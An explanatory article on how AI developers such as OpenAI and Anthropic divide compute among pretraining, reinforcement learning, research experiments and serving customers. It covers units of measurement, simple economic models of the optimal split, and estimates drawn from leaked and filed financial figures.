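# How AI developers divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and what it says about the driver of progress

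## What do AI developers use compute for, and how is it measured?

Compute is the work that AI chips do, or could do, for an AI developer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use it to build models and then to run them for users. They have less of it than they could use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and that it treats its chips as one shared pool for all its work. Chip time used to serve customers is therefore unavailable for research. A developer's compute split is the share of its compute that goes to each use.

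Forecasters want to know which use of compute has been the driver of progress, meaning the input whose growth accounts for most of the gain in capability over a period. They extend past trends into the future, and a trend can break when its main driver changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets a graph OpenAI published as a sign that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, the first stage of training. If so, a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of that progress.

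### One model, from pretraining to serving

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, chips run huge amounts of text and other data through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word). Each chip takes a share of the data, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, and calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. The chips then combine these corrections and update the weights, repeating the process for weeks or months. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain Llama 3 405B, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute.

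Developers want large clusters of identical chips for pretraining because no chip can start the next step until the others have finished, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole cluster. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, does not need thousands of chips to work in sync. Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, has a mixture of chip generations. Tom's Hardware describes that mixture as a handicap for xAI's training but workable for Anthropic, which has rented the site for inference.

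Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually train it further on written examples of good answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of computation as pretraining but far less data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model receives a task, such as a programming problem with tests, and generates several attempts, called rollouts. A grader, which may be the tests, a known answer or another model, scores each rollout. The chips then adjust the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

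Most of the chip time in this loop goes to generating rollouts, which uses the chips inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole passage already exists, so a chip can process all its tokens at once. The model writes a rollout one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored context from memory to do relatively little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

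Once a model is released, the developer serves it, which means running inference for customers and users. The weights no longer change. Copies of the model run on many separate groups of chips, and each group answers many requests at once. Serving compute depends on how many people use the model and how many tokens each answer needs. The token count rises steeply when the model reasons at length before it replies. Compute used this way to improve a single answer is called test-time compute.

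### Three nested splits

"The compute split" can mean any of these divisions, each of which sits inside the one before:

1. All of a developer's compute divides into research compute and serving. Research compute (the sources mostly write "R&D compute") is everything that goes into developing models.
2. Research compute divides into final training runs and everything else. A final training run is the pretraining and later training that directly produce a released model. The rest includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of models that the developer never releases, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list it.
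3. A final training run divides into pretraining and RL, with some supervised fine-tuning besides.

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and splits them evenly between research and serving, roughly the proportions that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI in 2025. It uses 5 of the 50 research units for final training runs, close to the tenth that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024. If RL takes half of the compute in those runs, it uses 2.5 units. "Half of the training compute goes to RL" and "RL in final runs uses 2.5% of the compute" are then both true. Someone who took the first statement to mean half of the developer's total compute would overestimate the share used by RL in final runs by a factor of twenty.

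Most confusion about the compute split comes from quoting one of these shares as if it were another, often because "training" can mean either final training runs or all research compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI takes that sum to be all of Anthropic's research compute, including experiments. If Anthropic divides its research compute anything like OpenAI did, treating the $4.1 billion as the cost of final training runs would overstate that cost several times over.

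Researchers also use RL outside the final training run, to test new tasks and grading methods in experiments that never lead to a release. The ratio of RL to pretraining in a released model therefore does not measure the share of a developer's whole research effort that goes to RL.

When several models share one base, the split also depends on whether compute is counted for each release or for all of them together. Denain and Wu count the pretraining of a base model only once, even if the developer released both the base and a later version of it. Suppose that pretraining takes 4 units and that the developer builds three releases on the result in a year, each with 2 units of fresh RL. Pretraining is two-thirds of the compute behind each release, but only 40% of the developer's total for the year, which is 4 units of pretraining and 6 of RL. Both figures are correct, but they suggest different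 things about where the effort is going.

### Where the categories blur

A chip that generates tokens does much the same work whether it is answering a customer, producing a rollout, writing synthetic data to train a later model, or helping an employee fix code. All of this is inference, but only inference for customers and users is serving. A developer could therefore spend most of its chip time on inference and only a minority on serving. Rollouts for a released model count toward its final training run, while rollouts in experiments count toward the rest of research compute, where Denain and Wu also put synthetic data.

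Staff use of a company's own models is harder to classify, and it is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of the company's models per day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures use list prices, the per-token prices outside developers pay. List prices include a profit margin, so the chips behind that use cost OpenAI less, but it does not disclose how much less. Anthropic counts internal use of Claude, its model family, as research and development, so the research share rises when its engineers use Claude more, even if the company runs no more experiments.

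Free users also complicate the measurement of compute used for serving. In the accounts that Tom's Hardware describes, serving appears as "cost of revenue", the cost of running Claude for paying customers. By the article's estimate, that was at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Free access is listed separately and could have added as much as seven percentage points.

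A developer's compute figures may leave out some of the serving of its models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales and books all of the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute. Such sales therefore count towards Anthropic's serving compute but, before 2026, Microsoft's sales did not count towards OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows each company's own convention and thinks that this choice may change its estimates of their compute by 10% to 25%. Estimates for laboratories inside larger companies have a further uncertainty. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, so Epoch AI has to guess what share of the chips the laboratory uses.

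Outsiders currently rely on company accounts, leaks and estimates, which come in different units. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that would clear up much of this confusion. Each company would record the GPU-hours of every workload, weighted by chip type, and label the workload as research, external inference, internal inference or monitoring (for instance, a classifier that looks for misuse). Dean and Larsen designed the log for outsiders who want to verify a slowdown in AI development.

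### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. People usually state the size of a training run in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, however much work it does. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells, but people use the term loosely for other AI chips. Company accounts record spending on compute in dollars.

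Getting from one to another requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which a job actually performs. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The bracket gives the number of operations one chip completes in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the job's total FLOP by it gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The table shows the calculation for a job of 10²⁵ FLOP at two levels of utilisation and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

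| | 30% utilisation | 6% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.07 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPU-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.4 million | 46.8 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $19 million | $94 million |

Chip utilization of 30% is plausible for pretraining and 6% for RL. At those levels, if a developer gave both stages the same number of GPU-hours, pretraining would perform five times as many FLOP as RL. If both stages used the same number of FLOP, RL would take five times as much chip time and money. A claim that RL "uses as much compute as pretraining" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip time.

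The factor of five is only an illustration. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Across these ranges, the pretraining figure could be anywhere from 35 times the RL figure (35% against 1%) to less than it (15% against 20%). The ranges are assumptions about the industry, not measurements from inside a developer. The price per GPU-hour is also uncertain, ranging from $1.50 to $3.00, so they draw 50,000 random combinations of the inputs and report the spread of the results.

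Utilisation also affects how research compute is split between final training runs and other work. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, which can lower utilisation, and Denain and Wu warn that their spending shares are not shares of FLOP. If final runs took 10% of spending at 30% utilisation and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

### H100-equivalents

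A developer may own or rent several kinds of chip, which run at different speeds. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. To add up capacity across different chips, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 × 10¹² per second. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 H100s and Nvidia's GB200 about 2.5.

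Developers disclose power or spending more often than chips, so Epoch AI has to convert those into H100-equivalents too. By its figures for power per chip, a megawatt runs roughly 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,200 H100s, so the compute in a gigawatt data centre depends heavily on when the owner installed the chips. To convert spending, it divides the annual total by the hourly price of a chip and the 8,760 hours in a year. For example, $1 billion a year at $2 an hour rents about 57,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the two methods nearly agree, giving 1.74 million from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher, at 506,000 against 384,000, although the error ranges overlap. Both methods count the chips available to OpenAI, and Epoch AI does not model how heavily they were used.

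An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to inference capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference (models working through long, multi-step tasks) grew almost twice as much as their 8-bit compute, which rose 2.6-fold. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic for such requests. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, though its lead in peak operations is much smaller.

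The index is calculated, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted output. Even at that level, the choice of unit can change a compute split. If a developer pretrained on older chips and kept its GB300s for rollouts and serving, inference would make up a smaller share of its compute in H100-equivalents than in tokens.

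## Why would the way compute is divided show what drives progress?

Developers publish few of the experiments in which they compare one use of compute with another, so outsiders seldom see directly what makes models better. Figures on how a developer spends its compute do sometimes come out, and forecasters treat them as indirect evidence. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers want more capable models.
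2. Developers know better than outsiders how much each use of compute adds to capability.
3. Developers can move compute from one use to another.
4. So if one use takes a rising share, the developer expects larger gains from it than from the uses that lose share.

Economists reason the same way when they infer what shoppers value from what they buy.

### How well the premises hold

Developers want models that are cheap to run as well as capable, and they can use a lot of compute just to make a model cheaper to run. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes ways to swap one kind of compute for the other. In one, a developer trains a smaller model on far more text than its size calls for. Training then takes about 16 times as much compute and each answer takes a fifth as much, with the same performance. Outsiders would see a large increase in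 pretraining compute with no gain in capability.

The premise that developers know their returns holds better for pretraining than for RL. Researchers can predict the result of a large pretraining run from a series of small ones, using measured relations called scaling laws. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes the lack of a comparable recipe as an obstacle to scaling up RL, where the result depends on both total compute and how well the base model suits the tasks. A developer may therefore increase its RL compute partly to find out what RL can do.

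There is decent evidence that developers move compute around. OpenAI reassesses its internal compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers use its models most, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that deciding how to allocate compute has become more painful over time. Fortune also gives a reason to distrust announced shares. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured at the time to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but about six sources said the team received far less.

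Developers have the least control over the split between research and serving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a developer may have a target for this split but that customer demand decides it. Developers have to order data centres a year or two ahead. If customers then want less than expected, research gets the spare chips, and if they want more, research gets fewer chips. Research can therefore gain share in a year when nobody has changed their mind about its value. Demand affects the split between pretraining and RL less directly, so spending there is better evidence of what developers believe about the value of each, though contracts and pauses can affect that split too.

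### The simplest model that makes the argument work

Suppose that a developer has a fixed amount of compute to divide between pretraining, P, and RL, R, and that

capability = P^a × R^b

The exponents a and b measure how strongly capability responds to each use. If a is 0.3, 1% more pretraining compute raises capability by about 0.3%. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The best split follows in four steps:

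1. One more unit of pretraining is an increase of 1/P in pretraining compute, so it raises capability by a proportion of about a/P.
2. One more unit of RL raises capability by about b/R, for the same reason.
3. If b/R is larger than a/P, the developer gains by moving a unit from pretraining to RL. Each such move lowers b/R and raises a/P.
4. The moves stop paying when a/P = b/R. At that point R/P = b/a, and RL's share of the total is b/(a + b).

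With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and 100 units of compute, the developer should put 75 units into pretraining and 25 into RL. One more unit of either would then raise capability by 0.4%. An outsider who sees this split and trusts the formula can infer that capability responds three times as strongly to pretraining as to RL.

The outsider learns only the ratio of the exponents. If a were 0.03 and b were 0.01, the best split would be the same, but each doubling of compute would produce about a tenth of the gain. A compute split therefore doesn't show how fast models will improve.

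Suppose a developer has already found its best split, with 75% of compute going to pretraining and 25% to RL. If it doubles its budget and keeps that split, compute for both uses doubles. Three-quarters of the gain then comes from pretraining and a quarter from RL, measured in logarithms so that the two contributions add up. For a developer at its best split, the use with the largest share of compute is therefore the main driver of progress.

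The formula b/(a + b) does not depend on the size of the budget, so growth in the budget alone should not change the split. Under this formula, if RL's share rises, either the exponents have changed or the developer had not yet reached its best split.

### Starting from a low base

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that a and b are equal and the developer knows it, but only 1 of its 100 units goes to RL, perhaps because it still has to build enough graded tasks or the software to run RL at scale. One more unit of RL is now worth 99 times as much as one more unit of pretraining. As the obstacles disappear, the developer moves to a 50–50 split.

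A developer can increase its RL compute fifty-fold and cut its pretraining compute by almost half while still believing, as it always has, that the two matter equally. An observer might well conclude from this shift that the developer now thinks pretraining matters less.

RL is the driver during this move. With both exponents at 0.1, capability rises by 38% although total compute is the same, and RL accounts for more than the whole gain because the cut to pretraining lowers capability. Extending this trend would be a mistake, because RL grew fifty-fold by taking compute from pretraining, and the developer can do that only once. For RL to grow fifty-fold again at the best split, the whole budget would have to grow fifty-fold. At that split, each doubling of the budget raises capability by 15%, half of it from pretraining and half from RL.

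The same figures would appear if RL had been nearly useless at first, making a 99–1 split correct, until researchers found a method that raised b to the level of a. In that case the developer's beliefs did change, and for good reason. An outsider cannot tell from the shares alone which of these happened, and would need direct evidence of what RL returned before and after the split changed.

### When one use replaces or depends on the other

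The formula also assumes that the exchange rate between the two uses, in percentage terms, is the same at every split. If 1% less pretraining takes 3% more RL to make up for it, that holds whether RL has 5% of the compute or 95%. A more general formula drops this assumption:

capability = (a × P^ρ + b × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are weights, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one use replaces the other. By the same reasoning, the best split is R/P = (b/a)^(1/(1 − ρ)). The table shows the result when RL has twice the weight of pretraining.

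| ρ | How the two uses relate | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Each depends heavily on the other | 59% |
| 0 | The original formula | 67% |
| 2/3 | Each can largely replace the other | 89% |

An outsider who sees RL getting 89% of compute and assumes the original formula would infer that RL has eight times the weight of pretraining, when it has only twice the weight. At the best split, RL's share still matches how strongly capability responds to RL, because the next unit of compute adds the same capability in either use. But that response changes with the split and the budget, so the outsider can't assume it will be the same next year.

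RL depends on pretraining because a model that never succeeds gives RL nothing to reinforce. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) represents this mathematically with a learner that receives a reward only if it gets every decision in a sequence right. With six decisions, a learner that gets each one right half the time earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts. At 90% accuracy, it earns a reward in 53% of attempts. Better preparation before RL therefore makes the same amount of RL compute far more productive.

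In the study's best division of compute among pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL, pretraining always received the most. As the total budget grew, RL's best share rose and then fell. It also rose when the worked examples for fine-tuning contained more errors. The study uses single-layer networks and leaves out the cost of collecting good examples, so the shares themselves do not carry over to real developers.

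Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related result by experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about positions, and then ran RL on chess puzzles, where software can check every move. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL therefore grew as total compute increased, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights.

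A developer in this position would raise its RL share because it had more compute, even if its view of both methods stayed the same. The two studies' results differ for very large budgets, where Patel and colleagues find that the RL share falls again. Neither study can show what happens at the scale of commercial models. The chess pretraining runs stopped at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is nearly eight million times that.

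In the chess experiments, the benefit of RL also depended on how capability was measured. RL consistently improved the models' chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For the larger models, it did little to improve the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, and additional pretraining was often more effective. Two developers with the same knowledge could therefore divide compute differently because they want different things from a model.

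### Average returns, marginal returns and beliefs

In both formulas above, a developer at its best split has moved compute between uses until the next unit would add the same benefit in each. A large share therefore isn't a sign that the next unit would do the most good in that use, though people often take it as one.

The average return is the total gain from a use divided by the compute it took, and it can be much higher than the marginal return. In the low-base example, the 49 units that the developer moved into RL added about 0.8% each on average, but the next unit would add 0.2%. A report that RL has brought huge gains for its compute is about the average return, so adding more compute could still bring small gains.

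Amodei makes the same point about research spending as a whole. He assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If a company with $100 billion of compute a year spent $70 billion of it on research instead of $50 billion, its model would be only 1.4 times larger, and "each dollar there is worth much less to you". He expects the company to do better by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. He therefore expects the research share to settle in the middle, "not 5%, not 95%".

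Even a split that perfectly reflects a developer's beliefs shows only what the developer expects, and developers have been wrong together before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for dividing a pretraining budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the division and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. An outsider studying those models in 2021 would have correctly inferred that developers expected more benefit from a larger model than from more text, but the developers were mistaken. The fact that several of them had made the same choice added little evidence for it, since they had read the same research.

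### Epoch AI's argument for equal spending on training and inference

The same kind of reasoning can predict a split before anyone has measured it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the coincidence that, by a rough count, a year of inference took OpenAI about as much compute as training a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training a large model at the time took roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training also calculates the corrections to the weights.

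Epoch AI argues that a sensible developer would choose this because it can trade one kind of compute for the other. Its main evidence is an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a typical technique cuts either training or inference compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI simplifies this by treating both factors as ten.

Suppose a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. If it uses ten times as much compute for training, it can cut inference compute by a factor of ten without making its answers worse. Its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

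The result does not depend on an exact ten-for-ten trade. Suppose the developer can save α factors of ten in inference by adding β factors of ten in training. If it raises training compute, T, by a small proportion βt, it can lower inference compute, I, by a proportion αt, so total compute changes by βtT − αtI. Where total compute is lowest, that change is zero, since otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would save compute. So βT = αI, and training's share is α/(α + β).

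The earlier formula also applies to the split between training and inference. If using ten times more compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 100, the developer should use two-thirds of its compute for training. Giving one use ten times as much compute as the other would make sense only if a tenfold increase in the first saved ten factors of ten in the second, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of an exchange rate that lopsided.

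Later estimates of the exchange rate also give moderate shares. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats ten times more inference as equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pretraining, based partly on Villalobos and Atkinson's work. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, compares models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the larger model needed about 111,000 tokens, while a model with a tenth of its training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The table applies Epoch AI's formula to each estimate.

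| Estimate | Exchange, in factors of ten | Training share |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, saving training compute | 1 of training for 1 to 2 of inference | 50–67% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, saving inference compute | 1 to 2 of training for 1 of inference | 33–50% |
| Forethought | 0.5 to 1 of pretraining for 1 of inference | 50–67% |
| MIRI | 1 of training for about 1.2 of inference | about 54% |

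MIRI's comparison counts tokens. A token from a smaller model usually takes less compute to generate, so the trade-off in compute is probably less favourable to training than it appears in the table.

The trade-off has limits. Epoch AI thinks that if its conclusion is wrong, the most likely reason is that developers have run out of known ways to reduce inference compute while inference still dominates their costs. Villalobos and Atkinson give reasons to expect such a limit. For example, a model cannot produce fewer than one answer to a question. In an earlier version of their work, they tried a function of the same general type as the ρ formula and concluded that it might not capture the trade-off well.

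Epoch AI also assumes that developers know in advance how many people will use their models. Under that assumption, a surge of customers should not change the split, because the developer would train more heavily so that each answer takes less compute, and training and inference would grow together. In practice, a developer cannot retrain its model as soon as new customers arrive, which is why Amodei can say that demand decides the split.

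### Whether later figures fit

At first glance, the prediction has held up. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 fits it, though Epoch AI estimates that research had the larger share in 2024. From press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI calculates that the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with the $4.1 billion for research, which makes research 60% of the two combined.

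This is weak confirmation, though, because Epoch AI claims only that neither use should get ten or more times as much compute as the other. Almost any split that keeps a company in business and competitive would meet that condition. Amodei reaches a roughly even split without relying on any trade-off between training and inference. He argues that a company that served nobody would have no revenue to buy next year's compute, and one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers.

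Serving can also pay for research directly. The analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million, and that the company can put the profit into training. A developer might therefore expand serving to fund more research later.

Whether the figures fit also depends on what counts as training. The 2025 figures compare all research compute with inference, but Epoch AI's derivation covers only the compute used to train the model that customers use. If final training runs still took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, as Denain and Wu estimate for 2024, the company used roughly ten times as much compute for inference as for those runs, a kind of gap that Epoch AI did not expect. The prediction still holds if experiments also count as training. Counting them is reasonable,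 since developers learn from experiments how to get more from each unit of compute, but the derivation does not cover them.

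## How much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers?

The figures for this split vary widely in quality. Anthropic filed the best ones with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and is legally liable for errors in them. OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing capacity draws, but its accounts have become public only through leaks, and it has postponed its own stock-market listing until 2027. Most of the other figures are outside estimates. Almost all the figures are shares of spending, not of chip time.

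### OpenAI

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors a breakdown of its costs for the year, in documents that journalists saw. It expected to spend $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, which makes the total $2 billion. It added the training figure to this because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. That gives $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers, so serving took about 26% of the two combined.

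Serving took 31% if the $1 billion was the whole bill and 23% if OpenAI spread the bill over three years, so the guess about instalments makes only a modest difference.

More importantly, these figures rest on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this spending was significant, though perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own. If it was $1 billion, for example, serving customers would have taken about 36% of all the compute used for OpenAI's models that year.

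A second leak allows a partial check. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron reported on OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published on Where's Your Ed At, and the Financial Times verified the documents. For 2024, the accounts list $7.81 billion of research and development and $2.65 billion of cost of revenue. The research figure is well above Epoch AI's $5 billion, as expected, because it also covers salaries.

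Cost of revenue is $0.85 billion higher than the inference figure shown to investors. The difference may be things other than compute, such as customer support, or inference may have cost more than OpenAI expected in September. If the whole difference was compute, serving took 35%, so the 2024 share was probably between 26% and 35%.

For 2025, Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly. The leaked accounts suggest a lower serving share. *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn* lists what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, under each heading:

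- $10.59 billion under research and development
- $6.05 billion under cost of revenue
- $0.53 billion under sales and marketing

These payments come to about $17.2 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was close to $17 billion. The payments to Microsoft therefore look like a good proxy for OpenAI's total compute spending. Serving took 36% of the payments, or 38% if the sales and marketing payments were for serving free users.

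The split would have been even if about $2 billion of the payments under research had been for serving, which could have happened if, for example, OpenAI booked some free use of ChatGPT as research. It would also have been even if OpenAI had bought about $4 billion of extra serving capacity, and no research capacity, from other suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI, and some of the payments may not have been for compute at all. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put Microsoft's part of OpenAI's cost of revenue at about 81%. That agrees with the $6.05 billion, since Particle News' *Leaked audited files show OpenAI lost 39 billion in 2025* gives a total of about $7.5 billion for that line. The remaining $1.45 billion could include more serving compute, and adding it to the cost-of-revenue payments would raise the serving share to 41%.

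OpenAI's serving share rose between 2024 and 2025 in all of these comparisons, but by different amounts. It rose by 24 percentage points if the 2024 figure comes from the investor documents and the 2025 figure from Epoch AI's even split, but by only about six if all of cost of revenue counts as serving compute in both years. Cost of revenue rose even less as a share of the two accounting lines combined, from 25% to 28%, though this is a poor measure of compute because the research line includes salaries and other costs.

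OpenAI's research compute grew substantially even though its share of total compute fell. Half of $17 billion is $8.5 billion, 70% more than Epoch AI's figure for 2024. Based on the payments to Microsoft, research spending would have more than doubled.

### Anthropic

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, outside figures for its 2025 compute spending totaled $6.8 billion: $4.1 billion for research, reported by The Information, and $2.7 billion for inference, calculated by Epoch AI. The prospectus put the total at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The outside total was about 7% lower, which is close, especially since Anthropic's figure covers "compute and infrastructure" and may include more than chips.

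Another leak also looks sound. Zitron reported in 2025 that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion with Amazon's cloud business from January to September, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion, according to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. His spending figure left out whatever Anthropic paid Google. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarises the amended prospectus, gives $2.545 billion of revenue and $4.38 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for those nine months. If the leak is right, Amazon received about 61% of that spending, which is plausible because Anthropic also rents chips from Google.

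In a leaked forecast, Anthropic expected to keep 50% of its 2025 revenue after the cost of serving paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The prospectus shows that it kept only 12% in the first half of that year, so it would have had to keep about 63% in the second half to reach 50% for the whole year. If Epoch AI's $2.7 billion is right, it kept about 51% in the second half and 41% over the year. These margins matter for the compute split because outsiders had to infer the cost of serving from margins like them.

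According to the prospectus, spending on compute for all purposes rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, while cost of revenue rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most 44% of compute spending in the first period and at most 27% in the second. These are upper limits because cost of revenue can include things other than compute.

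Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude used at most $119 million of compute in the first half of 2025 and $640 million in the first half of 2026. Serving customers, including free users, took at most 49% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first period and 34% in the second. The rest, at least $1.20 billion in the first period and $5.93 billion in the second, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

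Of the $6.6 billion increase in compute spending between the two periods, at least 71% went to research and internal use, at most 21% to serving paying customers and at most 8% to serving free users. Serving costs more than doubled, while research spending grew almost fivefold.

Serving's share of compute spending seems to have begun falling during 2025. Subtracting the first half from the full year leaves about $5 billion of compute for the second half. If the $2.7 billion figure for inference is right and covers the same costs as the prospectus line, serving took about $1.7 billion of that, or 34%. Its share would then have fallen from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 34% in the second half and 27% in the first half of 2026.

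Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November 2026. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion for the quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and $18.8 billion for the first nine months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the nine-month costs grew by $14.4 billion, or 329%. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with growth of 144% in the second quarter.

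These totals are consistent with quite different splits. In the first half, serving cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a quarter of the compute bill. The real share may well be higher, because Anthropic also buys compute at short notice when customer demand exceeds its capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that $5 billion of the bill was for compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute bought years ahead. If a company used expensive chips for customers and cheaper ones for research, serving would also make up a larger share of its compute spending than of its chip time.

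The table collects the figures for both companies. Anthropic's research column includes internal use, which OpenAI's leaked figures do not identify.

| Developer and period | Research | Serving | Serving share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Leaked investor documents, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
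| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0–6.6 billion | 36–38% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At most 49% | Filed accounts, with free access estimated by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press report for research, Epoch AI's estimate for serving |
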